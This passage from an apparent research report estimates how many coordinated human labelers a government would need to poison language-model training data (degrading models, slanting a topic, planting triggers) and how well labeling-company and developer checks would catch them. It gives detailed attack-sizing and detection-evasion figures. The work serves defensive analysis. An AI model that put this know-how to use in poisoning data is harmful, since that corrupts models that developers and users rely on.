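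The number of labelers needed also depends on whether corrupted labels replace honest ones or are added to them. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker who can only add new pairs to a dataset may need very many, but their own work shows that flipping a small set of well-chosen labels can mislead training. Coordinated labelers are closer to an attacker who flips labels, because a developer orders a fixed number of comparisons and every corrupted label replaces an honest one.

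### What real datasets imply

If everyone does the same amount of work and each item gets one label, corrupting 5% of the data takes 5% of the workforce. A dataset with few labelers is therefore easy to corrupt even if it is very large.

The figures for InstructGPT in the table below come from Ouyang and colleagues. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, which Meta collected in 14 weekly batches. Labelers in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India produced a newer dataset, Community Alignment, in 2025. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes it and gives figures for two older datasets, PRISM and one from Anthropic.

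| Dataset | Items judged | Labelers | Average per labeler | Labelers for 0.5% | Labelers for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 33,207 rankings | About 40 | 830 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic's public data | 169,352 comparisons | 115 | 1,473 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 2 | 1,418,091 comparisons | 1,418 (assumption) | 1,000 (assumption) | 7 | 71 |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 | 18 | 8 | 75 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | 65 | 18 | 180 |

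Labelers share the work unevenly, which the averages don't show. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Anthropic reviewed its workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of its data, or 4% each on average.

Rando and Tramèr ran their experiments on 42,500 comparisons from this dataset. If the same people labeled that part in the same proportions, each of the 20 labelers did about 1,700 comparisons. Two of them could have supplied the 5% that Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical for a real attacker to poison, and one could have supplied about eight times as many as the 212 that corrupted the reward model.

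Community Alignment spread the work more thinly, but it also had some very active labelers. One completed 249 conversations, compared with a median of 26. At the typical rate of 2.6 comparisons per conversation, that person made about 640 comparisons, so two such people could have corrupted 0.5% of the dataset. A government that could choose the most active labelers would need far fewer people than one that recruited at random.

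### Several labelers on each comparison

A developer can make corruption harder by giving each comparison to several labelers, a practice called redundancy. Suppose three labelers, assigned at random, judge each comparison and the developer takes the majority answer. The simple case then needs 3,000 labelers. Coordinated labelers hold at least two of the three votes on a share of comparisons equal to

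$$3s^2(1-s) + s^3 = 3s^2 - 2s^3.$$

The first term on the left covers comparisons with exactly two coordinated labelers, and the second covers those with three. To control 0.5% of the comparisons this way, $s$ must be about 4.1%, or 124 of the 3,000 labelers. Controlling 5% of the comparisons takes about 13.5% of the labelers, or 406 people.

Those numbers overstate the protection, because a coordinated labeler often doesn't need a partner. If the two honest labelers split, the coordinated one decides the result. Honest labelers agree about 73% of the time, so they split on 27% of pairs, and a lone coordinated labeler decides

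$$0.27 \times 3s(1-s)^2$$

of all comparisons. When $s$ is 5%, that is about 3.7%, against only 0.7% that the coordinated labelers win by majority.

The government's preferred answer would have won some of those pairs without coordination. Suppose the coordinated labelers always vote for the less popular answer, which an honest labeler picks 16% of the time. The chance that a vote goes to that answer is $e = 0.16 + 0.84s$, and the answer wins $3e^2 - 2e^3$ of comparisons. It wins 6.9% of the time without coordination and 10.6% with $s$ at 5%, an increase of 3.7 points. With only one label per comparison, the increase would be 4.2 points.

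Collecting three labels per comparison therefore does little to reduce the influence of a given share of the workforce. It helps mainly by tripling the workforce, so that 5% is 150 people instead of 50. With split pairs included, the government needs about 22 of the 3,000 labelers to change 0.5% of the results and about 196 to change 5%. Without them, it would need 124 and 406.

Coordinated labelers have more influence when comparisons are harder. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its labelers agreed about 63% of the time. If honest labelers split on the other 37% of pairs, and 5% of all labelers coordinated, the coordinated group would decide 5.0% of comparisons through those splits alone.

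The splits are concentrated among pairs of similar quality. Touvron and colleagues report that people agreed more often when one answer was clearly better. Near-ties also became more common in later batches, as the model improved. Deciding near-ties would do little general damage to a model, since the two answers are about equally good. It could still advance a political goal, because equally good answers may differ in slant.

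Labels may also carry different weights, which a head count does not capture. Meta's training required a larger gap between two answers' scores when a labeler had marked one "significantly better" rather than only slightly better.

The effect of redundancy also depends on how the developer uses the extra labels. In the model used by Kusaka and colleagues, the developer trains on every label separately instead of taking the majority label for each item. In their tests on artificial data, the number of labels per item made little difference to the cost of an attack. If a developer trains this way, a coordinated 5% of the workforce supplies 5% of the labels, however many people judge each pair.

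### One topic or one language

A narrow goal requires fewer flips but not necessarily fewer people. Suppose that 1% of the million comparisons concern one territorial dispute. That share is probably high, since OpenAI's labelers marked 7.7% of InstructGPT's ranking prompts as asking for opinions, or about 2,560 prompts across all subjects.

Corrupting a tenth of the 10,000 comparisons on the dispute takes 1,000 flips. If the labeling company assigns work at random, each labeler gets about ten of these comparisons, so the government still needs a tenth of the workforce, or 100 people, each flipping only 1% of their work. If the company instead sends all the comparisons on the topic to specialists, ten people do all of them, and one of those people could make all 1,000 flips.

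The share of labelers a government needs depends on what honest labelers think. If honest labelers divide evenly on the dispute and a tenth of all labelers always favor the government's position, that position wins 55% of the votes, which is a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.20. If the starting model is equally likely to take either side, training with a $\beta$ of 0.5 would make the government's position 1.5 times as likely as the other, and a $\beta$ of 0.05 would make it 55 times as likely. But if 84% of honest labelers reject the position, the government needs about 40% of the labelers just to reach an even split, which is 405 people under random assignment or four in the pool of ten.

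Some languages have only a small pool of labelers, even if nobody planned it that way. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where volunteers compare chatbots. About 77% of its conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each had less than 2%. If the million comparisons had the same mix, 50 labelers could do all the Chinese ones and fewer than 20 could do all the Japanese ones. Five people could supply a tenth of the Chinese labels, and at most two would be needed to supply a tenth of the Japanese labels.

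InstructGPT was a more extreme case. At least 96% of its data was in English, and the rest covered more than 20 other languages. If the ranking prompts followed the same pattern, those languages averaged about 66 prompts each. That is less than a tenth of one labeler's usual workload, so one person could have judged every prompt in a language.

A small pool is most useful to a government when its members live in one country. Every participant in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) lived in the United Kingdom. Labelers in mainland China may have made about 43% of the Chinese-language judgments in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. If a government directed 43% of a pool and the developer took the majority of three votes, the coordinated labelers would hold the majority on 40% of comparisons and cast the deciding vote on another 11%, where two honest labelers disagreed.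 Community Alignment would be much harder to influence. It averaged about 720 labelers per country, so directing a tenth of one country's pool would take about 72 people.

Even complete control of the labels may achieve little if the answers labelers choose between are too similar. In an experiment from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, an AI judge chose the training answers according to a single set of values, as if every labeler had followed the same instruction. One set was "traditional" values, such as religion, national pride and deference to authority. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices, first with demonstrations and then with DPO.

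When the answers came from repeated, independent requests to one model, the trained model gave the more traditional answer in only 48.9% of comparisons with the original, so training had no useful effect. When the answers came instead from a request for four answers with deliberately different values, the figure rose to 81.2%. Training toward "self-expression" values, however, worked to some extent even with independently requested answers. All the estimates of how many labelers it would take to slant a topic therefore assume pairs of answers that really differ on it. Developers who collect more varied answers to represent more people's values would also give coordinated labelers more to choose from.

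### Demonstrations and tasks

One person could be enough to plant a trigger through demonstrations. Souly and colleagues needed at most 90 poisoned examples for their language-switching trigger at every dataset size they tested. InstructGPT's training set had 12,725 demonstration prompts. If its 40 contractors had shared the writing equally, each would have handled about 320, so 90 poisoned examples would have been less than a third of one person's work.

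Llama 2 used 27,540 demonstrations. If we assume each writer produced 100 of them, Meta needed about 275 writers, and any one of them could have written the 90 examples the attack needs. If the attack instead required 5% of the data, it would have taken 14 writers. OpenAI also turned some labelers' instructions into several training examples each by pairing them with different worked examples, so one person's text could count more than once.

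Slanting answers about a well-known dispute would take more writers, since honest demonstrations on the topic would counteract theirs.

Tasks for reinforcement learning take longer to write. Assuming an expert finishes one a day, ten experts could write 200, the number Guo and colleagues used, in four working weeks.

### Obstacles to coordination

The simple calculations assume that every corrupted label reaches the intended model, but labelers often don't know who the customer is. If a labeling company serves five developers equally and mixes their work, controlling 5% of one developer's labels means recruiting 5% of the labelers for all five, which is five times as many people as if that developer had its own labelers. This would also corrupt the other four developers' data, which increases the chance that somebody notices. If a developer instead divides its order among four equal suppliers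 and the government can reach only one, the government needs the same number of recruits, but they make up 20% of that supplier's workforce.

Because assignment is unpredictable, some recruited labelers may never see a comparison on the chosen topic. If only one comparison in a thousand concerns that topic, a labeler who judges 1,000 comparisons sees one on average, and about 37% of labelers see none. Labelers also can't save effort by picking the most influential comparisons, because they don't see the whole dataset.

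Developers discard some of the data they buy. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons where the labeler expressed only the weakest preference. Meta left out safety comparisons where the labeler had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one. This filter would remove many attempts to teach harmful behavior, unless the labeler also lied about which answer was safe. Meta also set aside millions of demonstrations from outside sources and used a much smaller set from its own suppliers. If a developer discarded half of the coordinated labels and kept all the honest ones, the government would need about twice as many people.

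Training continues after a given batch of labels arrives. Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2's chat model with RLHF, collecting new comparisons on the latest version as it went. Someone who worked for a month would have contributed to about four of the 14 batches of comparisons. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, poisoned demonstrations worked best when they were spread evenly through the training data. Placing them all at the end did little if the learning rate was falling toward zero by then. Labelers don't control the order, but the usual shuffling of the data would help them by spreading their examples out.

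Large groups are also harder to keep secret. Assuming each participant independently has a 1% chance of talking, the chance that nobody in a group of $n$ people talks is $0.99^n$. That is 95% for five people, 61% for 50, 29% for 124 and under 2% for 406. Labelers might be less likely to talk if they feared their own government, and would be more likely to talk if the state approached many strangers clumsily. On both the InstructGPT and the Anthropic projects, labelers shared a chat channel with the researchers. Anthropic's labelers used theirs to report problems with pay, and could have reported a suspicious offer in the same way.

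These obstacles all favor small operations, such as recruiting a single team lead.

### Estimates by goal

The estimates below assume a simple case in which 1,000 labelers each judge 1,000 comparisons, with one label per comparison. They leave out the obstacles, most of which would raise the number of labelers needed. For general degradation, the estimates range from flipping 5% of labels at random, which nearly doubled one model's rate of harmful answers, to flipping 50%, at which point right and wrong labels cancel out.

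| Goal | Labelers needed | Main assumption | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | 50 to 500 | They flip every label | Moderate: several experiments, all on small models |
| Slant on one topic, work assigned at random | About 100 if honest labelers are evenly divided; about 400 if most disagree | The paired answers differ on the topic | Low: based on arithmetic, not on a direct test |
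| Slant on one topic, work sent to ten specialists | 1 to 4 | The government can reach people in that pool | Low, for the same reason |
| Trigger planted through comparisons | 3 if about 2,100 examples are enough; 50 if it takes 5% of the data | Labelers also write the prompts, and the developer reuses them in the final stage | Low: no study has separated number from share through full RLHF |
| Trigger planted through demonstrations | 1 | The behavior survives later training | Moderate that one person could plant it; low that it would last |

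## What quality control at labeling companies would catch

The estimates of how many labelers an operation would need assume that nobody notices it. Labeling companies check their workers, but mainly to catch carelessness, spam and fraud. Labelers coordinated by a government would be harder to catch, because they could be competent, work honestly on almost every item, and follow a hidden instruction on only a few.

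### Identity, location and skill

Before assigning work, a company can check an applicant's name, location and qualifications. Identity checks catch people who run several accounts or apply under a borrowed name, as North Korean workers do. Location checks are meant to catch people who use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. Neither check would stop a government that recruits existing labelers or pressures a labeling company in its own country, because those labelers give their real names and locations.

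Some companies have skipped even these checks. In 2025 Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale AI program that was supposed to use subject experts to train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT, according to Landymore's summary of the investigation, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. A former manager told Inc. that Scale did no background checks and didn't verify the degrees that clients required. Some spammers whom Scale caught came back using a VPN. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had removed spam before anything reached customers.

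Scale's documents also called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. The exclusion of Egypt either didn't last or didn't cover the whole company, because people there made up 15.4% of the code labelers for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, which Scale began supplying in August 2024.

Entry tests measure whether applicants can do the job, so coordinated labelers could pass them honestly, and a government could choose to recruit only people who have already passed. Passing is also weak evidence that a labeler can do later assignments. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union and advocacy group's survey of 160 American data workers, found that 87% regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Checking credentials doesn't establish who did the work. Huxiu mentions reports that some suppliers attach experts'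 names to synthetic data.

### Gold questions

Once labelers start work, the company can mix in gold questions, which are tasks with known answers. These are good at catching people who click at random. Suppose a labeler must get at least 16 out of 20 two-choice gold questions right. A random guesser has a 0.6% chance of passing, while a careful labeler who gets 95% of such questions right has a more than 99% chance.

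If the careful labeler also flips 5% of answers at random, the chance of passing is still 96%. If the flips all concern one topic and no gold question covers it, the labeler's score doesn't change. Research has also found that workers can sometimes recognize gold questions.

A company could write gold questions about sensitive topics, but it would need answers that everyone accepts. It could test whether labelers reject a false statement about who governs a disputed island, but it would struggle to test whether they choose the fairer of two accurate answers about the dispute. Even in technical subjects, the official answer can be faulty. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and that 59.4% of the 138 problems checked had substantial faults.

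Gold questions also enforce the views of whoever writes them. If a government recruited the team lead who writes them, the lead could mark the slanted answer as correct. Honest labelers would then fail, and the company's own quality control would correct or remove them.

### Redundancy

Collecting several labels for each item works well against independent mistakes, because careless people seldom make the same mistake on the same item. Coordinated labelers deliberately choose the same answer, so collecting three labels per comparison barely reduces the influence of a group that makes up a given share of the workforce.

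The rule for combining labels also matters. NVIDIA kept the three judgments, out of as many as five, that agreed best. If 5% of labelers coordinated, they would hold at least three of five votes on only 0.1% of comparisons, and the rule would usually discard their votes. If the coordinating labelers made up 43% of the pool, as labelers in mainland China may have for HelpSteer3's Chinese comparisons, they would hold at least three votes on 37% of comparisons, and on those the rule would discard the honest votes.

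Extra labels also let a company compare its workers directly, which it can't do if each item has only one label. But they cost money, so companies have an incentive to cut them. *Minority Reports* (2025) studies how a platform can cancel repeat assignments that are probably redundant before workers complete them. This makes sense when labelers' errors are independent. But if the first two labels on an item came from coordinated labelers, their agreement could lead the platform to cancel the assignment of an honest labeler who would have contradicted them.

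### What a drop in agreement reveals

A company with overlapping labels can calculate each labeler's agreement rate, meaning how often the labeler gives the same answer as someone else. Suppose a labeler normally agrees with others 73% of the time, about the rate for InstructGPT, and then starts flipping 5% of answers at random. On a flipped item, the labeler agrees with a colleague only when they would honestly have disagreed, which is 27% of the time. The overall rate becomes

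$$0.95 \times 0.73 + 0.05 \times 0.27 = 0.707.$$

Agreement also varies by chance, so the company might act only if the drop is at least three standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of the chance variation. For $n$ items it is $\sqrt{0.73 \times 0.27/n}$. A drop of 2.3 points reaches three standard errors when

$$n = \frac{9 \times 0.73 \times 0.27}{(0.73-0.707)^2} \approx 3{,}350.$$

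At ten minutes per item, that is 14 weeks of full-time work. The result is very different if all the flipped labels are on one topic and the company measures agreement on that topic alone.

| What the labeler flips | Items the company measures | Normal agreement | Agreement with flips | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all items, at random | All | 73% | 70.7% | About 3,350 |
| Every item on a topic that makes up 1% of the work | All | 73% | 72.5% | About 84,000 |
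| Every item on that topic | That topic only | 73% | 27% | 9 |
| Every item on that topic, with harder comparisons | That topic only | 63% | 37% | About 31 |

A company that looks only at overall agreement would therefore miss flips concentrated on one topic, but it could find them by sorting its data by topic. It would have to choose the right topic, and some labelers would have judged too few items on it to check. In the simple case of 1,000 comparisons per labeler, a topic that makes up 1% of the work gives each person about ten items.

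Nine items would also provide weak evidence against any one person. A labeler who flipped all nine would have only about a 54% chance of falling below the three-standard-error line, which here means agreeing on no more than two items. An honest labeler would have a 0.2% chance, so a company that checked 1,000 labelers on 100 topics each would get about 220 false alarms. The company could use the alarms to decide whose work to examine more closely, but it couldn't fairly dismiss people on this evidence alone.

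These calculations assume that the labelers used for comparison are honest. Suppose honest labelers choose the generally favored answer 84% of the time, while coordinated labelers always choose the other one. If 43% of the pool coordinated, each of them would agree with a randomly chosen colleague 52% of the time, compared with 49% for an honest labeler, so the coordinated labelers would look more reliable. This happens when more than about 40% of the pool coordinates.

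Measuring agreement between labelers can also miss a much smaller coordinated group if honest opinion is evenly divided. Two honest labelers would then agree half the time, and so would an honest labeler and a coordinated one. The company might notice someone who chose the pro-government answer ten times out of ten, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand, but an honest labeler with strong political views could easily do the same.

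### Why the Dawid–Skene method fails when errors are shared

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the classic method for estimating labelers' reliability when the correct answers are unknown. It first treats the majority choice on each item as provisionally correct and estimates how often each labeler is right. It then recounts the votes, giving more weight to reliable labelers, and repeats these steps until the results stabilize. In the full version, the provisional answers are probabilities, and each labeler has a table of error rates called a confusion matrix.

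For items with two equally likely answers, a labeler who is right with probability $p$ gets a vote with the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A labeler who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and outvotes two labelers who are each right 70% of the time and have weights of 0.85. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so the method counts that person's choice as evidence for the opposite answer, and a labeler who flipped every answer would therefore help the company.

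The method assumes that labelers make their mistakes independently. Suppose five people judge every comparison on one topic, and honest labelers choose the favored answer 84% of the time. If two of the five always choose the other answer, that answer wins the first majority vote 41% of the time. The method then estimates the pair's accuracy at 41% and the honest labelers' at 75%. In the next round it gives the pair slightly negative weights, so the honest labelers outvote them.

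With three coordinated labelers, the outcome reverses. They win every vote, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and the honest labelers' at 16%, and further rounds reinforce the error. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that in this family of models, a reliable labeler is one who agrees with the consensus.

A smaller group can succeed if the method gives each labeler a single reliability score across all topics. Labels from someone who is normally right 84% of the time get a weight of 1.66. If that person flips every label on a topic that makes up 1% of the work, the weight falls only to 1.61, so their accuracy on ordinary items still gives the flipped labels nearly full weight.

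The company could estimate reliability separately for each topic, but scores based on few items are unstable. Goyal and colleagues studied people who rated notes on social media posts. They split each person's ratings into two halves and calculated a reliability score for each half. The two scores had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. A score based on ten comparisons would probably be even less stable.

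### Methods built for dishonest workers

Several later methods assume that some workers want to do harm. According to *Minority Reports*, *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula and colleagues, 2017) tracks repeated disagreements and removes the workers involved after they finish their tasks. This approach is suited to catching workers who disagree often, but a labeler who gives dishonest answers on ten items out of 1,000 would create few extra disagreements, and honest disagreements would outnumber them.

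Another approach is to look for suspicious agreement among workers. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) identifies malicious workers mainly by their tendency to agree with each other on most tasks, whereas unskilled workers answer arbitrarily. Its method then uses the malicious workers' answers as information about the truth, and can be more accurate than if those workers had been honest. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) uses subspace clustering, which sorts data into groups with a common structure, and tests the method on real and artificial data.

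Methods that look for labelers who agree too often need pairs of labelers who judge many of the same items. If 3,000 labelers each judge 1,000 comparisons and every comparison gets three labels, two given labelers share an average of only 0.67 comparisons, so the company could hardly detect that they agreed too often. If ten specialists shared all 10,000 comparisons on one dispute, again with three labels per comparison, each pair would have about 667 in common on average. A small pool is easier for a government to corrupt, but it is also much easier for a company to monitor if each comparison gets several labels.

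Academic tests mostly collect more labels per item than labeling projects do. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) uses 14 datasets, ten of which average ten labels per item. Anthropic's public data had one label per item. The simulated attackers are also often cruder. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) mixed up to 40 saboteurs with 40 ordinary workers and five experts. Its two best methods stayed accurate until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool, though their results varied more from run to run as saboteurs were added. A simple vote weighted toward better-rated workers did worse than an ordinary majority vote once saboteurs reached about 30%. The experiment doesn't address saboteurs who work honestly on 99% of items.

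Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove a result that allows dishonest workers to behave in any way they like. A manager personally checks a few items and uses them to decide which workers' ratings to trust. Let $\alpha$ be the share of reliable workers, $\beta$ the share of good items, and $\epsilon$ the largest share of bad items that the manager will accept in the final collection. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the work required is

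$$\text{per worker: } \frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4}, \qquad \text{for the manager: } \frac{1}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}.$$

Neither quantity grows with the number of workers, so the manager's job stays manageable even on a huge project. The difficulty is making the tolerance for bad items, $\epsilon$, small enough. A dataset with 1% bad items could still have every item on one small topic corrupted, and reducing the tolerance from 10% to 1% multiplies the manager's work by 100 and each worker's by 10,000. A company could avoid much of that extra work by applying the method separately to sensitive topics, with a looser tolerance for each.

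### What tests on Community Notes found

No published study measures how well a labeling company's checks would catch coordinated labelers. The closest evidence comes from Community Notes, a program on the social network X in which volunteers write notes to add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Politically motivated groups have a reason to coordinate there, and X publishes the program's code and ratings.

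The system models the rating that person $i$ gives note $j$ as

$$r_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_i\delta_j.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $\alpha_i$ is the rater's generosity, $\beta_j$ is the note's quality, and $\gamma_i\delta_j$ measures how well the rater's politics match the note's. A note needs a high $\beta_j$, so support from one political side isn't enough. A filter also removes raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the system's decisions.

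Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. The coordinated raters rated notes honestly, except that they marked down helpful ones with one political leaning. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the system published none of the targeted notes, and its treatment of other notes hardly changed. If honest raters were politically polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, coordinated raters could block 90% of the targeted notes even when they made up only 5% of the total.

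The filter gave little protection, and turning it off made little difference to the results. It judged raters against the consensus, which removed most dishonest raters while they were rare, but beyond a certain share they shifted the consensus itself. Even when the filter caught many coordinated raters, most of the people it removed were honest.

Goyal and colleagues used 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election to test a possible improvement. They replaced $\beta_j$ with $\rho_i\beta_j$, where $\rho_i$ measures how closely a person's ratings follow the quality of notes after accounting for politics. People with a low $\rho_i$ have less influence.

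They first altered the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 of the 172,780 most active raters, so that some voted on politics alone, some voted at random and some always voted "helpful". The $\rho_i$ scores separated the altered raters from honest ones with an AUC of 0.951 to 0.975. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen honest rater scores better than a randomly chosen altered one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

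Goyal and colleagues then simulated 100 coordinated groups of raters with established records, who gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other political side. The new method reduced the average squared change these groups caused in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%. They give no AUC for these groups, so the high detection scores apply only to uncoordinated raters.

| Study | Attack | Size | Result |
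|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Uncoordinated raters mark down all helpful notes | About 12% of raters | The system publishes no helpful notes |
| Truong and colleagues | Coordinated raters target one political leaning | About 20% of raters | The system publishes none of the targeted helpful notes |
| Goyal and colleagues | Uncoordinated partisan, random or constant ratings | 1,000 to 100,000 raters | AUC of 0.951 to 0.975 |
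| Goyal and colleagues | Coordinated groups target good notes | 100 groups of 10 | 8% less damage |
| Goyal and colleagues | Coordinated groups target good notes | 100 groups of 40 | 39% less damage |
| Goyal and colleagues | Coordinated groups target good notes | 100 groups of 80 | 31% less damage |

The method helped least against the smallest groups. Each of their members added only about ten dishonest ratings to at least 50 genuine ones, which probably did little to lower their $\rho_i$. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could build up influence by rating honestly and then use it on a few targets. Coordinated labelers who worked honestly on all but one topic would be doing this.

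They also tried giving more weight to people with consistent ratings, a standard statistical technique, but this rewarded the most extreme partisans because their votes were the easiest to predict. A labeling company that treated consistency as a sign of quality could similarly reward labelers who always followed a hidden instruction.

Labeling companies have less data on each item than X does. Goyal and colleagues' dataset averaged about 123 ratings per note, while labeling projects usually collect between one and five labels per comparison. But the companies can require identification, add gold questions and choose who judges what, whereas volunteers on X choose which notes to rate. They can also look for a sudden change in outcomes for one kind of item, which Truong and colleagues suggest as a warning sign. In the simulation, the share of targeted notes that the system published fell from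 about 20% to 1%. To see such a change, however, a company would have to sort items correctly by political leaning, which Truong and colleagues found difficult to do from the ratings alone.

### Reviewers

After the automatic checks, a reviewer may read a sample of the work before the company delivers it. Suppose a labeling company produces 100,000 items, 100 of them corrupted, and a reviewer reads a random 3%. The sample will contain three corrupted items on average, and has a 95% chance of containing at least one. But the reviewer still has to recognize them, and three questionable preferences among 3,000 items would look like ordinary disagreement, especially if they came from different labelers.

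Reviewers are more useful for checking written work than labels. They can see that a demonstration praises a government or that a prompt contains a strange word, but a flipped label looks like a choice that another labeler might have made honestly. A slanted rubric criterion, such as one that rewards a country's official place names, would be harder to notice than the praise or the strange word.

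The Scale documents show how review can fail when reviewers are overloaded. The former manager told Inc. that there weren't enough people to track down the spammers, and that another department once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team. Because so much machine-written text was coming in, Scale advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool that looks for text written by ChatGPT. A labeler in a coordinated effort who wrote carefully and without AI would pass that check.

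Scale also kept publicly accessible spreadsheets that marked workers as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and listed some whom it had "mistakenly banned", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. At least seven confidential manuals for Google's work were also publicly accessible. Anyone planning a coordinated effort could use such manuals to learn what reviewers expected to see.

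In China, reviewers have missed far cruder cheating. The padded 5-million-yuan order that Z Finance describes was for 100,000 question-and-answer items on law, medicine and programming, at 50 yuan each. The main contractor paid regional data parks 30 yuan an item. The parks paid 12 to 15 yuan an item to campus agents and organizers of part-time workers, who gave the work to students. Buyers usually checked only 3% to 5% of a delivery, so the suppliers polished the first 5% and used scripts to generate the rest.

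This trick works only if the buyer checks a predictable part of the delivery. If 95% of the items were padding, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 2,850 padding items, and any reviewer would notice. Random sampling would stop this fraud with little effort, but it would do much less against 100 plausible labels on one topic.

Z Finance attributes the account to another Chinese outlet, Guixingren, and doesn't name the buyer, so the account is better evidence of how such a scheme works than of how common it is. Caijing's *数采商眼里的具身智能* (2026) ("Embodied AI in the eyes of data collectors") describes similar layers of subcontracting and falling prices in the market for robot training data. Buyers' staff may also have reasons not to check the work closely. Z Finance reports that some suppliers secretly promise shares or a cut of the profits to people who influence purchasing decisions.

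### Payment rules

Companies can also encourage careful work by refusing to pay for rejected items, offering bonuses for quality or closing the accounts of people who score badly. This makes spam less profitable if the company catches it, but at Scale, many spammers reportedly got paid anyway.

Withholding pay for wrong labels would hardly affect a labeler who flipped only a few. Someone earning $400 a month who flipped 1% of their labels would lose $4. A government that doubled the labeler's pay would be offering 100 times as much. The larger financial risk is losing the account, which depends on the company detecting a pattern.

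Peer prediction is a payment scheme for work with no known answers. It rewards each person according to how their report compares with other people's. According to Goyal and colleagues, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser showed in 2005 that this can make honest reporting the best strategy. The result assumes that the other people are honest too. In a small pool, coordinated labelers could earn rewards by matching each other, while honest labelers lost money for disagreeing with them.

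Pay and deadlines also affect how many honest mistakes labelers make, and deliberate flips are harder to detect when honest mistakes are common. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than half of the workers who had a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. If giving people more time raised agreement on a topic from 63% to 73%, a labeler who flipped every item on it would reach the three-standard-error threshold after about nine items instead of 31.

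## What developers can detect after the data arrives

A developer can run checks that no labeling company can, because it has data from several suppliers and the model trained on that data. Developers who buy data usually keep the final quality check in-house, according to Huxiu. Nobody has published a test of how well these checks work on labels from coordinated workers. Existing experiments use honest mistakes, labels that researchers flipped, or models that researchers trained to misbehave.

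### Comparing suppliers and relabeling samples

A developer can look for slanted labels by sending the same comparisons to two suppliers. Suppose honest labelers split evenly on a territorial dispute, but a tenth of one supplier's labelers always favor their government's position. That supplier's labels will favor the position about 55% of the time, and the other supplier's about 50%. The gap reaches three standard errors after about 1,800 comparisons from each supplier. At $1 to $10 a label, that costs between $3,600 and $36,000 for one topic. If 43% of the first supplier's labelers always favor the position, about 90 comparisons from each supplier are enough.

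A developer comparing labels from two suppliers has to choose the topic in advance, and a difference between them doesn't show which supplier is wrong. Even honest labelers in Taipei and Beijing would disagree about Taiwan. If a government controls the same share of both workforces, the comparison won't show a difference.

The developer can also have its own staff relabel a sample. But Anthropic's researchers agreed with their labelers only about 63% of the time, so most disagreements would be honest differences of judgment. AI judges are far cheaper, at less than a cent a label, so a developer could recheck a million comparisons for under $10,000.

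In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) mixed ordinary chats, in varying proportions, with poisoned conversations in which the assistant encouraged users with extreme views to commit violence or sabotage that would help a particular politician. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated 100 randomly chosen items from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven items with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated items were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of the three was.

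Lamerton and Roger call this kind of monitoring a primary line of defense, but their results suggest it would work less well against a smaller operation. In each test, two ordinary conversations out of roughly 90 also got the top rating, a false alarm rate of about 2%. If 100 conversations in a million were poisoned, the reader would raise about 20,000 false alarms. It would find about 40 of the poisoned conversations if it did as well as it did when 12.5% were poisoned. It would probably do worse, because a preference for one of two reasonable answers is much harder to notice than a call for violence.

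### Filtering out unusual labels and people

In the label-flipping experiments, removing the labels with the highest loss mostly failed. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), filters that look for items unlike a trusted sample were only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.6.

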